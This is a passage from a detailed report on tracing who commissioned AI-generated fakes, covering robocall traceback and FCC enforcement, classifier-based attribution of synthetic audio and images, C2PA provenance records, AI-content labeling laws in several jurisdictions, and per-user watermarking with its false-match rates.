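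Neither proposal had become a binding rule by July 2026. An FCC (2026) document from that month still cited the May item as a proposal, and Mondaq (2026) reported that the public had until 27 July to file final comments on the April one. In May the FCC adopted only the proposal for the upstream rules, though some trade coverage said it had "adopted" the rules themselves. Under the FCC's suggested timetable, the upstream rules would take effect at least twelve months after the final version is published, so they could not bind anyone before the summer of 2027.

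### Cutting off providers that do not answer

The FCC can already remove a provider from its database for ignoring traceback requests. On 13 November 2026, it removed eight companies and gave other providers two days to block their traffic (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*).

The procedure was slow compared with the 24-hour duty it enforced. The traceback group reported the unanswered requests in July 2025. State attorneys general warned one of the eight companies the following month in the Anti-Robocall Multistate Task Force's *Notice to Advantage Investors* (2025). The FCC emailed all eight in September 2025, giving them 14 days to respond, but waited until late August 2026 to issue an order giving them 14 more. That order (FCC, 2026) named nine companies, eight of which were removed in November, more than fifteen months after the group's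 first report. For an investigator with a live case, the threat of removal is useful mainly if it persuades a provider to answer before the process ends.

Keith counts more than 1,400 removals since January 2025. Most came in August 2025, when the FCC removed over 1,200 companies that had not corrected deficient filings. It had removed another 185 earlier that month, all of which had appeared in at least one traceback. A removed company needs the FCC's permission to file again, but its owners may try to return under a new name. The May proposal is partly meant to prevent this.

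### Where tracebacks stop

Calls from abroad remain difficult to trace, and the FCC reports that American robocallers, as well as foreign ones, send calls through foreign internet providers. The FCC can have a foreign provider's traffic blocked, but that does not reveal who commissioned the calls.

The share of tracebacks that end abroad fell from about half in 2020 to under 10% in 2025, according to *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary by TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software. The figure depends on where providers say they are based. In 2025, 30 or more new providers appeared in tracebacks each month, most of them registered as American. Some of the fall may come from foreign operators setting up companies in the United States.

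Resale puts more companies between the caller and the company that investigators can identify. One company may sell phone numbers or network capacity to another, which resells them to a calling platform with its own customers. An originating provider can then truthfully answer a traceback by naming only a business customer, as Lingo did. The FCC has told mobile service resellers that they must answer tracebacks too, but this helps only if they know who their customers are.

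Prepaid mobile service makes that less likely. Some callers use SIM boxes, which hold many SIM cards and place calls through ordinary mobile subscriptions. The traceback group traced 800 calls back to suspected SIM boxes in 2024, hoping police could find the equipment. If the caller bought the cards with little or no identification, the SIM box's location may be a better lead than the subscriber records.

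A trace can also end at the wrong name. The group has repeatedly found callers posing as legitimate telephone companies, sometimes with a web address that resembles the real company's. In about 7% of completed tracebacks in 2024, providers reported that someone had hacked their customer's account or system. Some of these customers were no doubt victims, but a guilty customer could make the same claim. In 2025, about 45 tracebacks led to a hacked calling platform that had sent spoofed calls with an A. In such a case, investigators would arrive at the victim of the break-in even if every company on the path answered honestly.

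Traceback doesn't cover voice messages sent through internet apps. The FCC's rules define a voice service as one that connects to the public telephone network and uses North American telephone numbers. Recordings sent between Signal users, like those from the person who impersonated Secretary of State Marco Rubio in 2025, never enter that network. They have no originating provider to find and no chain of carriers required to answer within 24 hours. Investigators have to ask the company that runs the app, which may have stored very little about the sender.

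## Identifying the generator from the file alone

If a fake arrives as a voice message on Signal, investigators have no telephone records to follow, but they usually have the recording. An analyst can try to identify the generator from the recording alone, which researchers call *model attribution* or *source tracing*. This covers only the first link of the generation route, from the file to a tool.

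### The traces and how analysts read them

Generators leave small statistical regularities in their output that people can rarely see or hear. Researchers showed in 2019 that each generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, left its own fingerprint in the pictures it made, according to *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026). These traces are by-products of a model's design and training, unlike watermarks, which developers add deliberately.

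To exploit them, researchers collect samples from a list of known generators and train a classifier to tell the samples apart. For speech, the analysis usually runs as follows:

1. The software cuts the recording into short segments, often after removing silence and noise.
2. A large speech model turns each segment into a list of numbers, its features. Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, used a model that had already learned from 4.5 million hours of speech, and averaged its output into 1,024 numbers per recording.
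3. The classifier compares the result with a typical example of each known generator's output and picks the closest.
4. If even the closest example is too far away, a well-designed system reports an unknown generator.

With images, analysts look for patterns in the pixels, and they can sometimes use part of the suspected generator. Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compresses and expands a suspect image twice with the candidate generator's components, then compares how much the image changes each time. Images that the candidate produced change in a characteristic way. For video, an analyst can examine the frames as images and the soundtrack as speech, and may correctly identify two different generators if the maker used two tools.

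### Pindrop's analysis of the fake Biden call

Pindrop published its analysis on 25 January 2024, four days after the calls. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, by the company's chief executive, Balasubramaniyan (2024), describes the method. Pindrop started with a 39-second clip, filtered out silence, noise and music, and reduced the audio to 8,000 samples a second to imitate a telephone line. It then cut this into 155 segments of 250 milliseconds.

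Pindrop scored each segment from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). The scores fell below its threshold of 0.3 after the first two seconds and stayed there. Traces of synthesis were strongest in phrases full of hissing consonants, such as "New Hampshire presidential preference primary", and weak in "What a bunch of malarkey". Pindrop also concluded that the maker had typed a script into the tool rather than converting an impressionist's voice.

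To identify the tool, Pindrop condensed the traces into what it calls a "fakeprint" and compared it with 122 text-to-speech systems. It reported a 99% likelihood that the recording came from "ElevenLabs or a TTS system using similar components", so another company's service built from similar components could have produced the same match. Balasubramaniyan does not report how often the method matches a recording to the wrong system, which makes the 99% hard to interpret.

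As a check, Pindrop ran the clip through ElevenLabs' own classifier, which gave an 84% probability that ElevenLabs' technology had produced it. Using the same classifier, Murphy and colleagues got 2% for the copy they had received from the New Hampshire attorney general and 84% for Pindrop's cleaned version. In March, Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, also got 2% with a copy from the attorney general, and another detector, AI or Not, rated the recording "likely human". A moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum said that the classifier worked only on the raw file, and according to Balasubramaniyan the only files available at first were recordings of the phone call. The 84% is therefore weaker support than it looks, because it depended on Pindrop's cleaning of the audio. However, Siwei Lyu, a forensics researcher at the University at Buffalo, reached the same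 conclusion as Pindrop after running a copy through ElevenLabs' classifier.

Four weeks later, Paul Carpenter confirmed Pindrop's match when he told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs. But one correct match is little evidence of how often the method fails, and Pindrop, which sells detection tools, had a commercial reason to publicize it and little incentive to publish any it got wrong. On 20 February, three days before Carpenter's interview, Pindrop (2024) launched a detection product called Pulse and advertised its part in the Biden analysis. Biometric Update's *Pindrop introduces voice deepfake detection tool, tracks down Harris spoof source* covers a later launch, which came with another match, for a fake of Kamala Harris.

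### When the generator is on the list

Academic tests do report errors. Neamtu and colleagues used MLAAD, a collection of 678 hours of synthetic speech from 140 systems in 51 languages. Their classifier, trained on samples from 120 systems, identified the right system 98.23% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99.76% after they merged different versions of the same system, which left 110 categories. A much simpler classifier using the same features reached 99.59%, so the task is close to solved when the files are clean and the list of candidate systems is complete.

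Results for images are nearly as good. *ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on about 640,000 images from 31 generators, 14 of them commercial. The methods averaged 90.4% on clean images, and the best reached 97.5%. *DNA* (2026) first assigns an image to one of six families of generators, then looks for the model within that family. With 24 candidate models, it got both right 89.11% of the time.

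Closely related generators are much harder to tell apart. Firc, Lička and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing*, trained classifiers on pairs of speech generators. The error rate was around 50%, no better than chance, when the two generators shared both their design and their training data. It was 2% for a similar pair trained on different data.

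Firc and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely partly on the voices and recording conditions in the training data. They cite an earlier experiment in which a standard accuracy score fell from about 0.99 to 0.74 once the speaker's identity was held constant. If they are right, cloned voices are a particular problem. Any good cloning tool could have imitated the president's voice in the fake Biden call, so a classifier that had learned to associate tools with voices would have had little basis for identifying the tool.

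Image classifiers have a similar weakness. When Mou and colleagues trained them on a single subject, such as cats, and tested them on other subjects, average accuracy fell to 45.6%, even though the correct generator was always among the candidates.

### After compression and editing

Fakes rarely reach an analyst as clean files, because messaging apps, social platforms and telephone networks compress them. *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness* (Shi, 2026) measured the effect on three speech classifiers, using recordings from a standard test set that covers seven text-to-speech systems. On clean audio, the classifiers scored between 0.86 and 0.98 on the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false matches. At the most damaging compression setting for each classifier, scores dropped by 0.62 to 0.76, leaving the worst affected at about 0.10.

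The drop in a classifier's score depends heavily on how the audio was processed. With Opus, a common format for internet calls, all three classifiers lost less than a point at 32 kilobits a second but at least 43 points at 6 kilobits. Shi also tested two conditions that resemble a telephone line, though separately and without margins of error. An 8-bit coding used on American phone networks made almost no difference. Removing the frequencies above 4 kHz lowered one classifier's score by 2 points and another's by 77. An analyst who receives a recorded phone call therefore needs to know how the particular classifier performs on telephone audio, which can't be inferred from its score on clean files.

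Blurring, shrinking and compression also make image classifiers less accurate. Across six such alterations tested by Mou and colleagues, average accuracy fell from 90.4% to 47.3%, though the most robust method, Omni-DFA, still averaged 90.0%. A method from Wang and colleagues also did well on images that had passed through three social platforms. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.86 and 0.97 at separating a target generator's images from others. The best score required sample images from the competing generators, so investigators would again need to know the candidate generators in advance.

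### When the generator is not on the list

A classifier that can only choose among known generators will match every file to one of them, even if the file came from a newer generator. Developers can retrain it, but *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) calls frequent retraining impractical given how quickly new speech generators appear. The alternative is to let the classifier reject a file as unknown.

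Bongini, Mandelli and colleagues (2025), in *WILD*, tested this with portraits from 10 generators that the classifiers had learned and 10 that they had not. They also applied up to three random edits, such as compression, cropping or blurring. Two of their methods show the difficulty:

| Edits | XceptionNet: known generators identified | XceptionNet: unseen generators rejected | Vision transformer: known generators identified | Vision transformer: unseen generators rejected |
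|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70% | 93% | 37% |
| One | 79% | 67% | 91% | 26% |
| Two | 61% | 66% | 89% | 20% |
| Three | 43% | 64% | 87% | 17% |

XceptionNet was the best at rejecting images from unseen generators, but even on unedited files it attributed 30% of them to a known generator. After three edits, the vision transformer attributed 83% of the images that came from elsewhere to a known generator, which weakens the case for using it in real cases even though it handled editing far better than XceptionNet.

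Neamtu and colleagues had more success with speech. When set to flag 95% of recordings from unseen systems, their classifier wrongly flagged only 2.04% of recordings from known ones. On an older version of the same collection, it was 89.2% accurate on unseen systems, compared with 44.8% for an earlier method. However, the main test had only ten unseen systems, all from the same collection as the training data.

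Firc and colleagues show that a classifier can perform much worse on data from elsewhere. Their classifiers judged whether two recordings came from the same generator, which can be done even for a generator nobody has studied before. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, their baseline classifier had an error rate of 8.6% on MLAAD and 30.8% on a different collection. When they allowed only one false match per thousand comparisons between recordings from different generators, it found about 19% of the true matches on MLAAD and about 1% on the other collection.

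### How often a match is right

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false matches if the tool it identifies is rare. This would happen if, for example, a tool made 2% of all fakes and a classifier described as 95% accurate recognized 95% of those fakes but also wrongly matched 5% of all other fakes to the tool.

Out of 10,000 fakes, 200 come from the tool, and the classifier correctly matches 190 of them to it. It also wrongly matches 490 of the other 9,800 to the tool, so only 190 of its 680 matches, or about 28%, are correct.

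This result depends heavily on the assumption about false matches. Suppose instead that there are 50 equally popular tools, all known to the classifier, and that its 5% of errors are spread evenly among the 49 wrong answers. Then only about 10 fakes from other tools are matched to this one, and 95% of the matches are right. The real number of false matches probably falls between these two cases, because errors cluster among related generators, and a new tool that resembles a known one could add many more. An investigator should therefore ask how often the classifier wrongly picks this particular tool, which its overall accuracy does not show.

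A match is also more likely to be right when the tool is popular. If the tool made 30% of all fakes, 89% of the matches would be right even under the harsher assumption. Lyu told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs' classifier was one of the first he tried because so many people used the company's software. That popularity also made a match to ElevenLabs more believable than the same score for an obscure competitor would have been.

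### Whose records to request

Even a correct match leaves many possible makers. ElevenLabs said in January 2024 that its platform had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. But with a match, investigators know which company to ask for account records, and the company may learn of misuse it didn't know about. ElevenLabs heard of Pindrop's findings within a week of the Biden calls, according to the source who told Murphy and colleagues that the company had traced the user.

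Investigators trying to find who commissioned a file often don't need to know the exact version of the model that made it. If one company runs every version, they would send it the same request for account records whichever version made the file, so merging versions, as Neamtu and colleagues did, loses little useful information. If the match is to an open-weight model, there may be no account records to request, and investigators may do better to focus on how the file was distributed.

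A weak match can be worth following up because the company may be able to check it. With the 28% match in the example, investigators would ask the wrong company nearly three times out of four, which wastes time but need not lead to a public accusation. If the company has kept its users' outputs and finds the recording among them, investigators no longer need the statistical match.

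## Signed provenance data and the laws on marking AI content

If the company running an AI generator attached a signed record to every file, investigators would not have to infer the generator from statistical traces. The best-known standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The European Union, China, India and California have laws that require AI companies to mark what their tools produce. The laws differ in what the mark must reveal, but none requires it to identify the user.

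### How Content Credentials work

A Content Credential, also called a manifest, is a block of data that usually travels inside the file it describes. The software that makes or edits the file builds the manifest in four steps:

1. It writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file, such as that an AI model generated it. C2PA requires every standard manifest to state whether the file was newly created or opened for editing.
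2. It computes a *hash* of the file, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes the content, and adds this as another assertion. The hash ties the manifest to that particular file.
3. It gathers the assertions into a *claim*.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the holder of the key.

Suppose a campaign worker uses a company's hosted service to generate a picture of a rival candidate asleep in parliament. When he downloads it, the company's server writes a manifest recording that an AI model created the image, and signs the manifest with the company's key. The standard doesn't require the manifest to contain his name or prompt.

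He opens the picture in an editing program that supports the standard and crops out a hand with six fingers. The program checks the existing manifest immediately and records the result because, as C2PA explains, the edited file will not contain the original picture needed to check the first hash later. The program then writes a second manifest, which lists the crop, includes the first manifest as an "ingredient", and carries a new hash and the editing company's signature.

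He sends the file to a reporter from a new email address. Her software recomputes the hash and compares it with the recorded one, checks the signature with the editing company's public key, and looks for the certificate authority on a list of trusted ones. If all three checks pass, she learns that one company's AI tool generated the picture and another company's program edited it, but she doesn't learn who he is.

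The record can also have gaps. If someone crops a signed picture in a program that ignores the standard, the picture no longer matches its recorded hash. If they then reopen it in a program that supports the standard, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop, according to C2PA, even though nobody recorded it. An AI image can even come out of editing with a valid signature and no mention of AI, because the specification allows software to omit the field that discloses it.

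### Whose identity the signature establishes

Both signatures in the example belong to companies' products. According to C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation*, the signer has typically been an application, an online service or a device since version 2.0 of the standard. An earlier version let people who helped make the content add their own credentials. Since July 2025, C2PA's certificates have gone to hardware or software that complies with its rules, according to slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a Linux Foundation project.

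This follows from what a tool can detect. An image generator can record that it used AI, and an editing program can list the changes it made, but neither detects who is using it or whether that person is working for someone else.

People who want their names in the record can add an *identity assertion*, an optional extension from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group. It lets someone prove control of a digital identity and state what part they played in making the file. A news organization might use its own certificate to do this. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions* describes how individuals can go through an aggregator, a third party that collects and verifies evidence of who they are.

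The evidence behind such a name can be indirect. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Identity Assertions and the Privacy Risks of Content Credentials* reports that Tim Bray examined his own credential and found that Adobe relied on LinkedIn for his name, LinkedIn relied on a company called Clear, and Clear relied on his government ID. An error at any step could put the wrong name on a file.

A forger could also insert a wrong name on purpose. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that a valid signature on an aggregator's credential proves only who controls the issuing identifier, and that anyone can create one type of identifier. The Initiative's software therefore trusts only issuers on an approved list. An investigator who finds a name in a fake should be at least as cautious, since the name may belong to the person the forger wants to blame.

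C2PA made disclosing identity voluntary to protect people who would be in danger if their names were attached to their work. Its guiding principles forbid the specifications from requiring the identity of anyone who makes a statement about a file. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, gives the example of a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show that she works for a news agency without revealing her name. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify her either, because a government might force it to.

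Requiring a name in the record would probably have harmed the photographer more than it helped investigators. Someone commissioning an illegal fake could choose a tool that ignored the standard, or delete the record before posting the file. The photographer could do neither, because she needs a valid record for people to believe her pictures.

### How far to trust a valid record

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the security of C2PA's specifications and tests several tools that check manifests. It concludes that the standard does not yet meet its own security goals and that people should not rely on it for journalism or legal evidence.

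If a signing key is stolen or misused, the certificate's owner can have the certificate revoked, but C2PA does not require checking software to look for revocations. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later checked the image, Adobe's tool showed the signature as valid, another tool showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

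Knowing when a tool produced a file would considerably narrow an investigator's search for one user among millions. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that a forger can replace a manifest's trusted timestamp without detection, which could mislead the investigator. They were also able to change the location recorded in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, because the phone had left that part of the file unprotected.

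Provenance records can also expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, though nobody had changed the file. An investigator should therefore check a file's provenance record on the day the file arrives and keep the result.

These findings are a stronger objection to using a manifest as proof than as a lead. An investigator can ask the company identified in the manifest whether it produced the file, and an honest answer would expose a stolen key or a false date. Hosted AI services are also better placed than cameras to produce reliable manifests. Young and colleagues, whose employer Microsoft co-founded C2PA, consider records from ordinary offline cameras too insecure for high-confidence results. They think a manifest signed in a secure environment can support such results if a hidden watermark is linked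 to it.

Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. For example, someone might make a genuine photograph of a politician look fake by changing a patch of sky with an AI editor and publishing the result with its valid AI mark. To reduce the confusion, Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which part of a picture the tool changed.

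### When the record is missing

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a user can easily remove the metadata before posting a file. The metadata is often lost even when nobody tries to remove it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip it.

A missing provenance record would be suspicious only if nearly every honest file had one, and IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* suggests that hardly any do. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found these records, called manifests, in 15 of the 6,845 images (0.22%) in its July 2026 sample, up from 0.09% in May. The count can't show how many of the other images once had a manifest and lost it.

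C2PA's remedy is what it calls a durable credential. The company keeps a copy of the manifest online and makes it possible to find that copy from the picture or sound itself:

- With a watermark, the tool hides an identifier in the content. Software reads the identifier from a stripped copy and uses it to look up the stored manifest.
- With a fingerprint, the company computes a code from how the content looks or sounds and stores it with the manifest. Software computes the code again from the stripped copy and searches for a close match. (This is different from the traces that a generator leaves by accident, which researchers also call fingerprints.)

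A watermark holds far less information than a manifest but is more likely to survive a screenshot, so Jia and colleagues consider the two most useful when one can be used to find the other. If the watermark and manifest disagree, a reviewer has a specific reason to investigate. Young and colleagues favor watermarks for recovering manifests automatically. They consider fingerprints costly to use at scale and unable to give high-confidence results, but valuable to a human analyst working on a serious case.

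C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* warns that a watermark or fingerprint may lead to an earlier manifest containing information that someone later redacted. This could help identify a careless forger, but it could also expose a witness who had deleted her name from a video of police violence.

The most useful recent figures on how social platforms handle AI content come from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. In March 2026, it reported on more than 200 images and videos that it had made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October. These figures measure labeling, which is not quite the same as preserving metadata.

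A platform can keep a file's metadata but fail to label the file, or label it correctly but strip the metadata from the copy that users download. An investigator with legal authority should ask the platform for the file as the user uploaded it, which may contain more metadata than the public copy. Some failures began with the AI company. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to its AI images. Meta used an older metadata tag, which IPTC says Instagram recognized in some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

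### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the requirement now covers both. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026).

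Article 50 requires the mark to reveal only that the content is artificial. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, goes into more detail. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the law. By 18 November, 103 organizations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the section for AI providers (European Commission, 2026). ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden recording, was not on the list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 and show their compliance in some other way.

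For most images, audio and video, the Code's signatories must use both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark. The Code does not mention C2PA in its rule on signed metadata, but IPTC (2026) considers it the only technology that fits the description. The metadata must show whether AI generated or altered the content. The Code also recommends including the names of the AI system and the company, along with the time of creation, and allows companies to add the model's version number.

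The Code advises companies to leave privacy-sensitive information out of signed metadata. If a user asks to include personal details, or if they are strictly necessary, it recommends putting them in a separate field. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organization, had complained that the second draft included privacy protections for watermarks and logs but not for signed metadata. The final version added them.

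Even a mark that doesn't name the AI provider can lead investigators to it. Each signatory must offer a tool that checks whether content came from its own AI system, so a positive result identifies the provider. Investigators may now have to try one company's tool after another, but signatories have until 2 February 2027 to introduce a way of directing people to the right one. Police, regulators and journalists get free, unlimited access. They can also download a signed result containing the time of the check and a hash of the file, which would help show later that nobody had swapped the file.

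The Code does not ensure that the company can then find the user, because logging outputs is optional and the Code explicitly creates no general commitment to keep prompts.

### Chinese, Indian and Californian law

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible or audible labels in many situations, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The hidden label must show that the content is AI-generated and include the provider's name or code and a content number. That number may be more useful than the provider's name, because it might let the provider find the item in its logs.

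Chinese platforms must check for these labels when users post content. If a platform finds or suspects that a file is AI-generated, it must add its own name or code and its own content number to the metadata. A copy that keeps both labels therefore identifies the AI company, which is a lead for the generation route, and a platform where somebody posted the file, which is a lead for the distribution route. But anyone who strips the metadata removes both leads.

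India issued amendments to its Information Technology Rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. Companies whose tools create or alter synthetic content must label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar mark. The mark must include a unique identifier for the "computer resource" used. This clearly covers the tool, but the wording leaves unclear whether each item needs its own identifier. If a company used the same identifier for all its output, the mark would narrow the search for the person who commissioned an item no further than the company's name would.

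The Indian rules address users' identities separately from the mark. Companies must warn users that if they use a tool unlawfully, their identity may be disclosed to the victim in accordance with the law. Disclosure requires the company to know who the user is, which the identifier does not guarantee.

California's AI Transparency Act was due to start in January 2026, but a 2025 amendment delayed it to 2 August 2026. It applies to generative systems that have more than one million monthly users and are open to the public in the state, and it covers images, video and audio. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the hidden mark must give the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent website.

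Each company must also offer a free detection tool, but the tool may not display *personal provenance data*, which is data that could reasonably be associated with a particular user. A victim who uploads a fake can therefore learn which company to contact, but not which user made it. From 1 January 2027, large platforms will also be barred from knowingly stripping provenance data that meets a recognized standard, as far as technically feasible. This rule addresses the loss of metadata on upload more directly than Article 50, which places its marking duty on AI providers.

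| Rule | Starting date | AI system | Company | Individual item | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published June 2026 | Recommended | Recommended | Only the time of creation, recommended | Advises against |
| China | 1 September 2025 | Not required | Name or code | Content number | Not required |
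| India | 20 February 2026 | Yes | Through the tool | Unclear | Not required |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Name and version | Name | Unique identifier and time | Not required |

### From a mark to a sponsor

If ElevenLabs had attached a signed manifest to Carpenter's fake Biden recording, voters would not have received it, because a telephone call transmits sound but not the file's metadata. A watermark in the audio might have reached them, but only if it survived the telephone line.

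The manifest might have survived in the copies that Carpenter and Kramer emailed. But investigators got Kramer's emails only after Life Corporation named him, too late for the manifest to help find him. It could have confirmed the link to ElevenLabs without Pindrop's analysis. A content number might then have led to the account behind the recording, and so to Carpenter, who made it, but nothing in the file would have shown that Kramer had hired him.

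A mark would be more useful if the victim received the file itself but investigators could not trace the sender through the distribution route, as with an image emailed from a throwaway address. Investigators would know from the mark which company to ask, without relying on a classifier.

A sponsor can still avoid the mark by using an open-weight model, even though Article 50 applies to open-source systems and the European Code encourages developers to build watermarking into their models. The Code acknowledges that companies cannot always protect a signing key on a user's own machine. Someone who extracted such a key could sign a fake so that it appeared to come from that company's product, which would send investigators to the wrong records.

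## Watermarks that identify the user

No law described so far requires an AI company to identify the user in its marks, but a company could choose to. It would hide a different signal in each account's output, rather than the same signal in everything its generator produces. An investigator with the company's decoder and list of accounts could then trace a copy directly to the account that produced the content, even if the copy had no metadata.

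A *zero-bit watermark* shows only that a given generator was involved. A *multi-bit watermark* carries a short message, such as a model version or an account number. A *user-identifying watermark* uses a different hidden signal for each account.

A company can also use zero-bit marks to identify users. The detector for such a mark looks for the pattern produced by one secret key. If each account has its own key, the company can try all the keys and see which fits best. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) tested this in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, with twelve zero-bit methods and up to 16 accounts. Every method identified the right account for at least 96% of outputs. They set each detector to wrongly accept 1% of other accounts' outputs, which is tolerable with 16 keys. With a million keys, about 10,000 wrong ones would match each file, so a large service would need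 a much stricter threshold and a stronger signal.

### Giving each account its own string

The fullest study of user-identifying marks is by Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-Based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*. Their scheme works as follows:

1. When someone opens an account, the company assigns it a string of 64 ones and zeros and stores the string.
2. Whenever the account generates an image, an encoder hides the string in the picture. Some encoders make tiny changes to the finished image, while others shape the random noise from which a diffusion model starts.
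3. When the company receives a suspicious image, a decoder reads 64 bits from it. It returns 64 bits even for an ordinary photograph that has no watermark.
4. Software compares those bits with every stored string. If the closest string agrees in at least 90% of positions, which means 58 of 64, the software names that account. Otherwise it names nobody.

Suppose the campaign worker who generated a picture of his rival asleep in parliament strips the metadata, which removes the signed record, and posts the picture on a platform that compresses it. The decoder might misread three of the 64 bits, but the other 61 would match his string. Another user's string would match only about 32 bits by chance, so the software would still identify the campaign worker's account.

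The scheme works best if no two accounts have similar strings, so the company chooses each new string to differ as much as possible from the existing ones. Finding the best possible string would take too long, but Jiang and colleagues' approximate method takes about 24 milliseconds per account. Among 100,000 accounts, the two most similar strings differed in 17 of their 64 places, compared with eight for randomly chosen strings. An image passes the threshold for an account if the string decoded from it has at most six errors, so the same image can pass for two accounts whose strings differ in eight places, but not for two whose strings differ in 17.

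### How well it worked

Jiang and colleagues tested the scheme on images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2, with 100,000 simulated accounts and 100 images for each. On unedited images, the software identified the right account more than 94% of the time even for the account with the worst results, and its accuracy was below 98% for fewer than one account in a thousand. It made no errors for 85% of accounts with Midjourney and DALL-E 2 images, and for 60% with Stable Diffusion images.

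Average accuracy stayed close to 100% when the researchers increased the number of accounts to a million. For 100 million accounts, they calculated that accuracy would be at least 99.99% if the decoder read 99% of bits correctly. Taking a majority vote across several images known to share a source raised average accuracy from 99.8% to 100.0%.

The developers ran these tests on their own scheme, using images only 128 pixels square. The tests mostly measure how often the software recognizes a marked image, but the danger to an innocent user comes largely from images the service never made.

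### How often an unmarked image matches somebody

If the decoder reads 64 random bits from an unmarked image, each bit has an even chance of matching the corresponding bit in a particular user's string. For at least 58 bits to match, at most six can differ. Of the 2^64 (about 18.4 quintillion) possible strings, 83,278,001 meet that condition, so the probability of a false match with that user is about 4.5 in a trillion.

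The software compares each image with every user's watermark string. With a million users, the chance that an unmarked image matches at least one string is about a million times the chance that it matches a particular one, or 4.5 in a million. A platform that checked a billion unmarked images would get about 4,500 false matches. If the same search also found 1,500 real matches, three of every four people it named would be innocent.

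With 1.2 billion users, the chance of a false match rises to 0.54% per image, or about one in 185. A billion unmarked images would then produce about 5.4 million false matches. The risk is large enough to matter even when an investigator checks a single suspicious file.

The company could reduce the risk by requiring a closer match, but it would then miss more of the images it made. The last column of this table shows how many marked images would pass if editing caused the decoder to misread 5% of bits, with each error independent.

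| Bits in string | Matches required | Users | False matches per billion unmarked images | Marked images recognized after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 58 | 1 million | 4,500 | 96% |
| 64 | 58 | 1.2 billion | 5.4 million | 96% |
| 64 | 62 | 1.2 billion | 135 | 37% |
| 128 | 116 | 1.2 billion | 0.0001 | 99% |

If the string is twice as long and a match still requires about 90% agreement, accidental matches almost disappear and the mark becomes slightly easier to recognize. Each extra bit halves the chance that an unmarked image reproduces a user's whole string by luck, which is enough to offset a doubling of the number of users.

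Fitting more bits into a picture is difficult. With HiDDeN, one of the marking methods that Jiang and colleagues tested, the decoder read 97% of bits correctly in 48-bit strings for the 1% of users with the worst results. Accuracy for this group fell to 90% at 64 bits and 84% at 80. At 80 bits, those users' images would usually miss a 90% threshold, so a large service would need a method that can carry long strings reliably.

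The arithmetic also assumes that unmarked images produce random bits, but real decoders favor some values. For 100 million users, random bits would give a false-match rate of about 0.045% per image. Jiang and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 6% by allowing each bit a 55% chance of agreeing with a user's string. The same formula gives a ceiling of 52% for 1.2 billion users. Jiang's team considers the ceiling loose, and their experiments produced almost no false matches. But the experiments used only 1,000 unmarked images, far too few to measure a rate of a few in a million. With 128-bit strings, even a 55% chance of agreement per bit would produce no more than about two false matches per billion images.

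An investigator can also reduce the risk of a false match by comparing the image with fewer accounts. If other evidence has narrowed the search to 20 people, the chance that an unmarked image matches any of them is about 9 in 100 billion under the random-bit assumption. A match among those 20 is much stronger evidence than the same match found by searching every account.

### Why text is harder

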